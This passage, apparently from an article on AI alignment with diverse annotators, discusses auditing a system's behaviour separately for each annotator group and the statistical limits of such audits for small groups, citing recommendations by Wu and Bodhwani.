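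For the audit, the developer would record annotators' categories but train on their individual labels, past judgments or answers to questions about values. It would then test the system separately on labels from each group. In the 10 percent example, a model of individuals could learn which members of the minority object. The audit would show that the system permits something 90 percent of the minority flags. The developer would still have to choose an aggregation rule, but could no longer treat the overall rate of 0.27 as the whole result.

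Small groups make the audit less reliable. Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting the number of people and the uncertainty for each group. An audit of 20 groups at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce one false alarm on average even if the system served them all equally well. It can also miss a real problem in a group with 14 annotators, or in a group that nobody thought to record.

The same caution applies to what a model learns within a category. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to check with people what a learned component means before treating it as a constituency. They also call for comparing demographic attributes, observed judgments, values and learned representations on the same questions with similar training budgets. Until researchers do this, the case for combining category audits with finer models rests on each method's separate strengths, not on evidence that the combination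 works better.
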